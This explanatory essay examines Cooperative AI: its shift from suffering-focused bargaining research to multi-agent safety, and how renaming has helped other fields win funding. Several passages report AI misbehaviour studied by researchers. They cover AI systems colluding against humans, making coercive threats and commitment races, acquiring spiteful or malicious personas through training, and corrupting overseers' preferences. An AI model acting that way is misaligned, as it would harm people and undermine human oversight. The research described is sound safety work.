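The suffering-focused group's original reason for the research does not appear in any of the three. In the 2025 report, this may be because the authors wanted to base each risk on real events or experiments wherever possible, which no one can do for suffering on an astronomical scale. They also use the word "welfare" narrowly. In a footnote to the case study on shared resources, they explain that it means how far a group of agents achieve their objectives, not their wellbeing. On that measure, suffering counts only if it affects some agent's objectives. None of this settles whether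 the broader agenda still helps to prevent s-risks.

The name has changed too. The 2026 call combines "multi-agent", a label Dafoe and colleagues had rejected, with "AI safety", and a later page is titled *Cooperative AI Foundation's $10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. "Cooperative AI" appears in the call only as part of the foundation's name. "Safety" now shows outsiders what the research is for, as "cooperative" was meant to. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA joined under this newer label.

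## Does Cooperative AI reduce the risks that its first backers cared about?

Nobody knows whether Cooperative AI has made extreme suffering less likely. The suffering-focused group hoped that research on bargaining would keep powerful AI systems from carrying out terrible threats, but no system yet has the power to cause suffering on that scale. The case for the field therefore rests on the assumptions that its research promotes cooperation more than coercion, that advanced systems would not learn to avoid conflict without that research, that findings about today's agents apply to much more capable ones, and that the field still studies threats.

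### An ability that helps both traders and extortionists

In March 2022 Clifton, then also a research analyst at the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave a seminar there with Sammy Martin, a PhD student. They discussed a danger raised in both 2020 agendas, that skills useful for cooperation can also be used to coerce, as the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) explains.

An invented example shows how commitment can bring both benefit and harm. In a trade, a buyer pays 4 in advance for a service that the buyer values at 8 and that costs the seller 2. In a threat, a threatener demands 5 from a target and would lose 2 by carrying out the threat. Six in ten targets would then lose 10 and the other four would lose 7, but the threatener can't tell which kind it faces. Everyone knows how likely an agent is to keep a commitment.

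| Chance that agents keep their commitments | Trade | Threat | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | The buyer would lose 2.4 on average, so there is no trade | No target would pay, so Threatener makes no threats | None |
| 60% | The buyer gains 0.8 on average | Targets who could lose 10 pay, and the rest refuse | 24% |
| 90% | The buyer gains 3.2 on average | Every target pays | None |

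If Threatener carries out 60% of the threats that are refused, a target that could lose 10 expects to lose 6 by refusing, so it pays the 5, while one that could lose 7 expects to lose only 4.2, so it refuses. Threatener makes 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 2 = 2.52 on average, so it has enough reason to keep threatening. It carries out 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of all its threats.

Going from 20% to 60% makes the trade possible but also introduces new harm. At 90% nobody suffers the threatened harm, though every target loses 5. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton warned of a similar pattern, in which perfect commitment and disclosure might remove some causes of conflict even if a partial improvement makes conflict worse. He added that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supported the worry that more credible commitments could lead to more threats and greater losses overall.

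Clifton and Martin's answer was differential progress on cooperation. They argued that the foundation should work on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". In the table, this would mean raising the reliability of promises to trade to 90% while leaving that of threats at 20%. The buyer would then gain 3.2 on average, and nobody would bother to make a threat.

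Human law usually helps people commit to agreements but not to threats. Courts enforce contracts, but, as Clifton pointed out in his 2020 agenda, the law doesn't usually let people arrange to be imprisoned if they fail to carry out a threat. This asymmetry may be harder to create for AI systems, because a system that can rewrite its own goals could commit itself to a threat without a court.

The Cooperative AI Foundation uses the idea of differential development to choose research topics. It invites proposals on how far the differential development of beneficial abilities is possible, including whether a particular ability is likely to help or harm cooperation overall. It is less clear how reviewers apply the idea to an ordinary project, such as one on negotiation, which might help either party.

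No one seems to have measured differential progress either. Clifton and Martin argued that the foundation would need a rigorous definition and measure to know whether it was succeeding, and they called their own attempt "early-stage". Hatz's project at Uppsala could produce a test of coercive ability, but a full measure would also require estimates of how much the same ability raises joint welfare and how much of it companies would have developed anyway.

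That last comparison is the basis of the best reply to the dual-use objection. In a beginner's introduction also called *Cooperative AI*, a newcomer to the field recalls having the same worry about its list of abilities. The newcomer is still worried, but adds that other people are developing these abilities anyway, and that the field's task is to study them and encourage the beneficial uses. This is a good defence of research that tests existing agents, but a weaker one of research that invents a new way to make commitments, because the field may itself be supplying the ability.

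### Would advanced systems cooperate without help?

Much of this work may be unnecessary if sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. Dafoe calls this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broadly human abilities or better. If the hypothesis is true, the systems most capable of catastrophic conflict will also be the best able to avoid it.

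Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) set out what would have to be true for research on conflict to matter in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They named two necessary conditions, each of which can hold in either of two ways:

1. AGI systems will not always avoid conflict by themselves. Either fighting is not costly by the standards of their own goals, or they become able to fight before they become able to avoid fighting.
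2. Work on AI alignment does not make work on conflict redundant. Either aligned systems can still get into conflicts that their overseers would reject on reflection, or researchers can make conflict less likely even if alignment fails.

Clifton gave three reasons why very capable systems might still fight. A system may know how to build a more transparent successor but fall dangerously behind its rivals if it stops to do so. Early systems may learn to start wars before they learn to inspect each other or redesign themselves. And it may be impossible to summarize how willing a very complex civilization is to fight, so that others can find out only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

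Honesty and reliable commitments also wouldn't prevent the commitment races described earlier. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before learning that their demands add up to 120%. A system could promise to back down if the demands clash, but its rival would then have a reason to demand more.

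A spiteful system may also lose little by its own standards when it fights. In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, both sides preferred peace if A's share was between 40 and 80. If each side also counts half of the other's payoff as a loss to itself, that range shrinks to between about 53 and 67. If each counts the whole of the other's payoff, both accept peace only if A's share is exactly 60, and almost any disagreement about the odds could start a war.

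The second condition is harder to establish, because an aligned system should normally check with its overseers before doing anything drastic. Clifton and colleagues described cases in which this would fail: people might choose a design early on that can't make the necessary commitments later, an AI system might unintentionally corrupt its overseers' preferences, or a catastrophe might leave nobody for the system to consult. They thought that even if alignment fails altogether, coarse changes to training might still keep a system from becoming spiteful. This matters especially to people worried about s-risks, because a conflict involving a misaligned system could be worse than extinction.

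Some support for the first condition comes from outside the group. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model to argue that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AI and humanity, partly because people find it hard to measure an AI system's abilities or interpret its workings. Two AI systems might be better at examining each other, so the argument doesn't fully apply to conflicts between them.

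None of this shows that research on conflict is the best use of money. In its introduction to the 2022 work, the Center on Long-Term Risk assumes that expected losses from catastrophic conflict are high enough to be worth considering. It also acknowledges that people are more likely to disagree about how probable and severe such conflicts are, and how well particular remedies work, than about whether the research could ever help. *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions* gives a very basic quantitative model for comparing cooperation work with alignment work, but such a model needs estimates that nobody can make with much confidence.

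Clifton and colleagues also left out the possibility that better cooperation could help AI systems collude against humans, though they noted that an overall assessment should include it. So even if the conditions hold, the research might do more harm than good.

### Do findings about today's agents carry over?

Much of the field's evidence comes from language models and small learning programs that are far less capable than the systems the argument is about. DiGiovanni sees the same difficulty in the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans to test how current models bargain. He expects clear mistakes to appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases and is unsure how well the results will apply to future systems. He still expects the tests to be worthwhile, because researchers will get better at designing them and safety teams at AI companies will find concrete examples helpful. If the tests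 are less informative than he hopes, the group will put more effort into theory.

A proof about programs that read each other's code does not become outdated when a company releases a new model. But proofs, too, may not transfer to real systems. Some of the results DiGiovanni relies on assume that an agent can verify exactly how another would have acted in different circumstances, and it is uncertain whether any real system will allow this.

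The best reply is to study the process that produces a trait rather than one model's behaviour. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it had looked at whether reinforcement learning on games of pure conflict makes systems spiteful in other settings. If it does, developers could avoid such training for later models too. The group had not yet published the results. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute supported the work with grants, so in this case the field was paying for research on one of the group's original concerns.

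### The Center on Long-Term Risk after 2021

After its work on the 2022 conditions, the group kept looking for reasons to value cooperation. *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser* gives one that goes back to Hofstadter's letter. If our decisions are correlated with those of agents in distant parts of the universe, we may have reason to act on a compromise between their values and ours. In that case, even well-aligned AI systems would need to cooperate with agents that want different things.

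By 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk was relying more on other organisations to put its ideas into practice. Its *2025 Plans* describe many promising ways to reduce s-risks as "routed through" the AI safety community, leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes. The group therefore planned to spend most of its research effort on language-model experiments that outsiders could understand and build on. It wanted to be known as the leader in one area by the end of the year.

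The Center on Long-Term Risk considered three areas. The closest to Cooperative AI was how models behave in long interactions with each other, including negotiations. Another was how AI assistants could help with research on strategy. The group chose the third, the "personas" that models develop in training. A persona here is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together, and the group is most interested in malicious traits such as spitefulness, sadism and a liking for punishment.

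Some of this work has been influential. Members of the group helped show that training a language model to write insecure code can also make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending violence or claiming that AI should enslave humans. This happened in up to half of the cases tested, according to a summary in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Overview*. The group also led work on a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the bad trait during training and leave the request out afterwards. This makes the model less likely to show the trait when nobody asks for it.

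This research has less to do with bargaining than the 2020 agenda did. A sadistic system might cause suffering for its own sake rather than to gain leverage. But spite also makes conflict more likely, and malevolence was already one of the group's priorities in 2020.

The group also began to study when its interventions would still help after accounting for side effects, work it called "strategic readiness". In the review of 2025, it warned that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, and that its own work on personas and safe Pareto improvements might reduce s-risks or "could make things worse". It was developing tools to tell which, though most of that research was not public. So the group expected its best-known projects to work mainly through other people, and it had not settled whether they were safe to put into practice.

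Some of its researchers have questioned long-term planning more generally. In "Bracketing Cluelessness", a 2025 paper listed in the group's research overview, Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé argued that people often cannot tell which of their options will have the best consequences in the far future. They developed ways to set aside the effects someone is clueless about, and concluded that this favours helping in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. Their argument would count against funding Cooperative AI to prevent s-risks, but not necessarily against funding it to stop today's agents from harming people.

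### The 2026 programme on safe Pareto improvements

The group's work closest to its original concern is now a research programme on safe Pareto improvements, which make a failed negotiation less harmful without changing what the parties demand. DiGiovanni set out the programme in April 2026, after a February workshop on how AI companies could encourage these improvements.

He considers safe Pareto improvements unusually robust because they should avoid two common dangers of trying to reduce conflict. Teaching an AI system to demand less makes it easier to exploit, and teaching it to demand more makes clashes more likely. In one of his examples, A always demands half the influence over a new AI system's values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if talks fail, they will fight for control without the device.

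DiGiovanni thinks advanced systems will probably use such arrangements by default, so he accepts much of the objection that capable systems will cooperate anyway. But he argues that the stakes are high enough to justify making this outcome even more likely, because people or early AI systems could rule out these arrangements by mistake. For example, developers might adopt the seemingly sensible rule that a system can't change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, that rule would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal. An exception for that case might have little downside.

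The programme has three parts:

- Tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or make plain mistakes in reasoning about them.
- Theoretical work on when agents would choose to take part, leading to a proposal that AI companies keep the option open.
- Preparation for handing some of the research to AI assistants, including a test of which tasks they can do reliably.

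A form of moral hazard complicates the theoretical work. Suppose A demands 60% whether or not B joins the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that B would not join. B's decision doesn't change A's demand, but the prospect of a less harmful conflict has already raised it. DiGiovanni does not know whether agents must rule out only changes made in response to B's decision, or this earlier increase as well. If they must rule out both, developers may have to give a system its surrogate goal before it makes any bargaining commitments.

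He is also cautious about how companies might use the work. Training models to avoid one mistake could have large, harmful side effects, so the group looks for narrow, obvious failures and does not try to change how models bargain in general. The group also plans, by default, to keep its test of AI research ability internal, because companies could use the test to improve abilities that have other, more dangerous uses.

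The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (July 2026) attributed slow progress to "very limited capacity" and announced a four-week online course to train more people. Of that summer's eight research fellows, six were working on personas and only one on safe Pareto improvements.

### Division of labour or departure?

Neither organisation seems to have announced a division of labour, but their statements are loosely consistent with one. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that Clifton's 2020 agenda "remains influential" on its priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements. It says it now studies harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. Its course advertisement listed Cooperative AI as an "adjacent" area and invited people from that field who wanted the risk of conflict to inform their work. In 2021 the Center had referred to "our work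 on Cooperative AI", so it now seems to see the field as separate from its own work but related to it.

For the Center on Long-Term Risk, this is partly a departure, since its largest research effort is now on personas rather than bargaining, though it still works on the problem of threats. The foundation never specialised in s-risks, so it has not departed from that aim. The change is clearer for the funder and its advisers, who supported a broad field because they were worried about catastrophic conflict. The Center still lists Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's main funder, among its donors, so Macroscopic can support general work on cooperation through the foundation and more specialised work through the Center.

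The objection that the broad agenda no longer covers threats is therefore only partly right. The foundation has funded studies of spite and of how to measure coercion. Nathaniel Sauerberg gave the first talk in its fellows' series, on safe Pareto improvements, which was announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*. He was also mentoring the one summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk who worked on the subject. People who care about these questions still move easily between the two organisations.

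But there are few of them, and most of the new money is for other work. The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to raise $400,000 to expand its work and build up its reserves in 2026, while the foundation and its partners offered up to $10 million through a funding call that did not mention threats. Much of the research funded by that call may make ordinary dealings between AI agents safer. The foundation may be relying on the suffering-focused Center to study the worst conflicts, but the Center says it does not have enough people to do so.

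## What do studies of other fields say about renaming research to win support?

Like scientists in other fields, Dafoe and colleagues wanted a name that would tell outsiders what their research was for. In the 1910s and 1920s, promoters of "colloid science" sought support by presenting it as the study of a fourth state of matter and the key to understanding life. Research by sociologists and historians on how such names catch on suggests that a good name helps but rarely succeeds without money, jobs and well-placed allies.

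### Umbrella terms

Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe names that cover many kinds of research and connect them to something governments or the public want, such as "ageing research". Biologists who study ageing already had the word "biogerontology", but the plainer phrase links their work to worries about an ageing society. British research councils planned to invest £486 million in the subject. The phrase probably didn't bring in most of that money, since the councils were responding to a forecast that a quarter of the population would be over 65 by 2051.

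Rip and Voß compare the process to a market. Scientists adjust the wording of their proposals, and sometimes the research itself, to what policymakers currently care about. Policymakers need worthwhile things to fund and a way to justify their budgets, so they also look for promising fields and occasionally start one. An umbrella term succeeds when both sides can use it, which Rip and Voß call "clinching". Research programmes, centres and journals follow, along with arguments about who belongs.

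A funder may therefore need the name as much as the scientists do, without anyone being deceived. A successful name can also help research keep its support after bad results. In the 1990s, some governments and cities invested in projects for the "information superhighway". When the projects failed, the governments and cities blamed the particular circumstances and invested in more.

Rip and Voß acknowledge that people can recognise a clinching event only in hindsight, which weakens their theory because such an event is easy to find in the history of any field that succeeded. They had also worked in both of the fields they used as case studies.

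### What else a new field needs

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat new schools of thought as rather like political movements. They study organised groups that try to change a field in ways other people in it resist. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser's 2014 interview with Frickel, lists their four main claims. A movement is more likely to begin when high-status people are unhappy with the direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed if its members can get resources such as funding, jobs and prestige, have places to meet possible recruits regularly, and present their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people already in the field.

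Only the last of these is about presentation, and a name is only part of presentation. On this theory, a well-named field with no jobs for its graduates would struggle. Frickel also told Muehlhauser that good new ideas are necessary but not enough, because their supporters still have to build alliances. He and Gross offered their claims as a starting point, not as the result of a systematic survey. The claims are about what makes success more likely, so no single field can prove or disprove them.

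The research on presentation began outside science. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, studied two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood groups. They started from the premise that people join only if a movement's way of seeing a problem fits their own, and they described four ways of achieving this fit. Suppose a group wants to stop a pesticide from killing bees:

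- **Bridging** connects the group with people who already agree, such as beekeepers.
- **Amplification** emphasises something the audience already values, such as a living countryside.
- **Extension** adds an issue that matters to new supporters, such as the health of farm workers.
- **Transformation** changes how people understand the subject, for example by persuading farmers that bees are worth money to them.

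The group can use bridging and amplification without changing what it does. But if it uses extension sincerely, it will have to spend some of its time on farm workers.

The speaker matters as well as the message. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, report that peace groups asked former members of the defence establishment, including an admiral, to speak at rallies because audiences would find them credible. If a field gains a new name and eminent supporters at about the same time, it is hard to tell whether the name or the supporters impressed people.

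Money can also determine the message, so a message that seems to have attracted funding may instead have resulted from it. In a 1996 study cited by Benford and Snow, Valocchi found that the American civil rights movement's emphasis on rights and integration depended less on public appeal than on who controlled funding and whom politicians favoured or repressed.

There is less evidence about messages that fail. Benford and Snow mention a study of why feminist ideas met resistance in the Czech Republic after communism, and call it one of the few to examine a failure. Studying mostly successes can show what successful movements have in common, but not how many others did the same things and failed.

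### Molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation was a major patron of science before it took up molecular biology. According to *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976), Rockefeller charities spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all of it on buildings, equipment and endowments. Of the $11.9 million that went to the natural sciences from 1929 to 1932, only $368,000, or about 3%, paid for individual research grants. The trustees preferred to support whole institutions, partly because they feared accusations of dictating the course of research.

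Warren Weaver, who took charge of the natural sciences in 1932, had a more specific plan. He had trained in mathematics and physics and thought the tools of the physical sciences could answer questions about living things, so from 1933 he chose projects that fitted this idea. The Rockefeller Archive Center says that he and his staff looked for scientists who worked across disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems. They supported the chemist Linus Pauling, among others. Another chemist, Leopold Ruzicka, received a grant of $58,800 from 1938, and his support rose to $150,000 in 1946, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable.

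Weaver first called the programme "vital essences" and then "experimental biology". In the Rockefeller Foundation's annual report for 1938, he wrote of "a relatively new field, which may be called molecular biology", and that name lasted (the passage is reprinted in Today in Science History's *Warren Weaver Quotes*). The programme was already five years old, so the name cannot have attracted its initial funding.

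The new name may have helped with later funders. By the 1950s government and industry were supporting the field on a larger scale, and the Rockefeller Foundation was moving its own money into agriculture. But the Rockefeller Archive Center attributes the interest from government and industry to the field's rapid progress. It is also unclear how quickly the name caught on. The archive says that scientists soon adopted it, whereas Infoplease's *molecular biology* dates its use in the present sense to W. T. Astbury in 1950.

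Weaver changed the research itself by paying people to apply methods such as X-ray crystallography to biology and by recruiting some who had been working on other things. It is less clear how much of the field would have developed without him. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* notes that historians disagree about whether he and the Rockefeller Foundation deserve so much credit, and about whether their policies neglected other promising research. The more flattering account comes from an archive that holds the foundation's records.

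### Nanotechnology

The word "nanotechnology" was in use long before most of the field's funding arrived. An engineer named Taniguchi coined it in 1974. From 1986, Eric Drexler used it for a much more ambitious idea, "molecular manufacturing", in which tiny machines would build products molecule by molecule. Drexler promoted the idea through the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that now also funds work on multi-agent security.

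Many scientists who worked at the nanoscale didn't call their work nanotechnology. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can produce images of individual atoms, won a Nobel Prize in 1986 and described their work as surface science. A British programme was called a nanotechnology initiative from 1986, but it failed to interest industry. Switzerland began a funding programme in 1994, and Germany and Sweden followed in 1996, but these programmes supported specific topics in existing fields.

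The big change came in the United States, where Mihail Roco, an adviser at the National Science Foundation, organised a meeting in 1997 of government agencies that funded scattered research of this kind. The agencies formed a working group, and in early 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Its supporters promised a third industrial revolution. Other governments compared their spending with America's and worried about falling behind. British research councils later repeated an estimate that products using nanotechnology would add $1 trillion to the world economy by 2015.

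Scientists responded by using the word more in grant proposals and in the names of their institutes. Rip and Voß cite a count of 18 nanotechnology journals launched by 1998 and 165 by 2010, of which 23 had stopped publishing. These figures exaggerate the growth in new research, because some of the papers would previously have appeared in chemistry or materials science journals.

The name existed for 26 years before it attracted much money. It became valuable when a well-connected official persuaded several agencies to cooperate under it. After 2000, however, it was sensible for individual scientists to adopt the label when seeking funds, because the programme already existed.

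At first, the research changed less than its name. According to Rip and Voß, early funding was somewhat indiscriminate and let scientists pursue their existing interests. Later, governments wanted more for their money. A Dutch research consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010 could describe its work as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to connect much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on studying possible risks.

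### What a label can cost

Drexler did more than anyone to make nanotechnology exciting, but he couldn't control how others used the word. Once governments were funding the field, its leading scientists wanted to distance themselves from his predictions, and it became common to dismiss his idea of molecular manufacturing as science fiction. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had been inspired by Drexler's vision but argued against it in a well-known debate in 2003. Drexler replied, without much success, that his was the real nanotechnology. A field can thus win support under a label and lose sight of what the label's first promoter wanted.

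A broad label also makes it difficult to discuss the field sensibly. The question "Is nanotechnology safe?" has no single answer if the word covers both computer chips and stain-resistant trousers. The European Commission began to write "nanotechnologies" in the plural partly for this reason. Benford and Snow report that frame extension has similarly led to disputes within movements about whether a movement has stayed true to its principles and who owns which issue.

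Big promises can also disappoint people. Nanotechnology produced useful things, including better coatings, tyres and tennis racquets, but these fell short of a new industrial revolution, and venture capitalists began to withdraw. Some promoters then switched to the label "green nanotechnology". By then, researchers who disliked the word "nanotechnology" could not easily avoid it, because programmes and institutes were using it.

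### Four explanations and how to test them

When a field gets a new name and then more money, there are at least four possible explanations. The name may have attracted the money. A patron may have created the field, and the name followed. Two groups of researchers may have arrived at similar questions and needed a shared name. Or something outside the field may have made people want the research.

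More than one of these explanations predicts a rise in funding after the name appears, so the rise alone is weak evidence for any of them. Suppose a field receives $2 million a year, changes its name and later receives $10 million a year. Over the same period, funding for similar fields that kept their names grows fourfold. The renamed field would probably have reached $8 million anyway, so the name would explain at most $2 million of the increase. If a patron had promised that $2 million before anyone suggested the name, the name would explain none of the increase.

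The explanations make different predictions about other things:

| | Order of events | Who pays | What happens to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The name attracts funds** | The name comes before the money | Funders who ignored or rejected the work under its old name | It stays much the same |
| **A patron creates the field** | The patron's plan comes before the name | At first mainly the patron, who would support similar work under other names | People take up problems the patron has chosen |
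| **Two lines converge** | Both groups publish on the problem before they share a name | Each group's existing funders, and later some joint ones | Both agendas survive, and joint work grows |
| **Outside events create demand** | The event comes before the rise in funding | Several funders, who also support similar work under rival names | It moves towards the new problem |

Molecular biology fits the second explanation best, since Weaver had a plan and a budget before he had the name. Nanotechnology partly fits both explanations, because individual scientists used the name to attract funds, but a government programme had made the name worth using.

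Research on sustainability shows how the last two explanations can combine. A United Nations commission popularised "sustainable development" in 1987, when international programmes on climate and the global environment were already running, and governments endorsed the idea at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Over the next two decades, scientists and funders tried several names, including "global change research", "earth system science" and, from 2001, "sustainability science". In 2012 they launched a joint programme called Future Earth. No single name had become standard by then, yet research centres had opened in Japan, Sweden and Germany. Political demand explains their opening better than the appeal of any one label does. Separate programmes also gradually joined together, which looks like convergence, although Rip and Voß note that some scientists relabelled existing work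 to qualify for grants.

Convergence is the hardest of the four to establish, because two groups with similar ideas may have read each other's work. Dated drafts, letters, and the sources each group cited before they met can help, though citations are less useful for detecting private conversations.

The best evidence that a name attracted funds would be a funder that rejected a proposal under the old name and then accepted much the same proposal under the new one. Such cases are probably rare in public records, since few funders publish the proposals they reject. The next best evidence would be a funder's letters and minutes from before the name existed, because they would show whether it already wanted to support the research.
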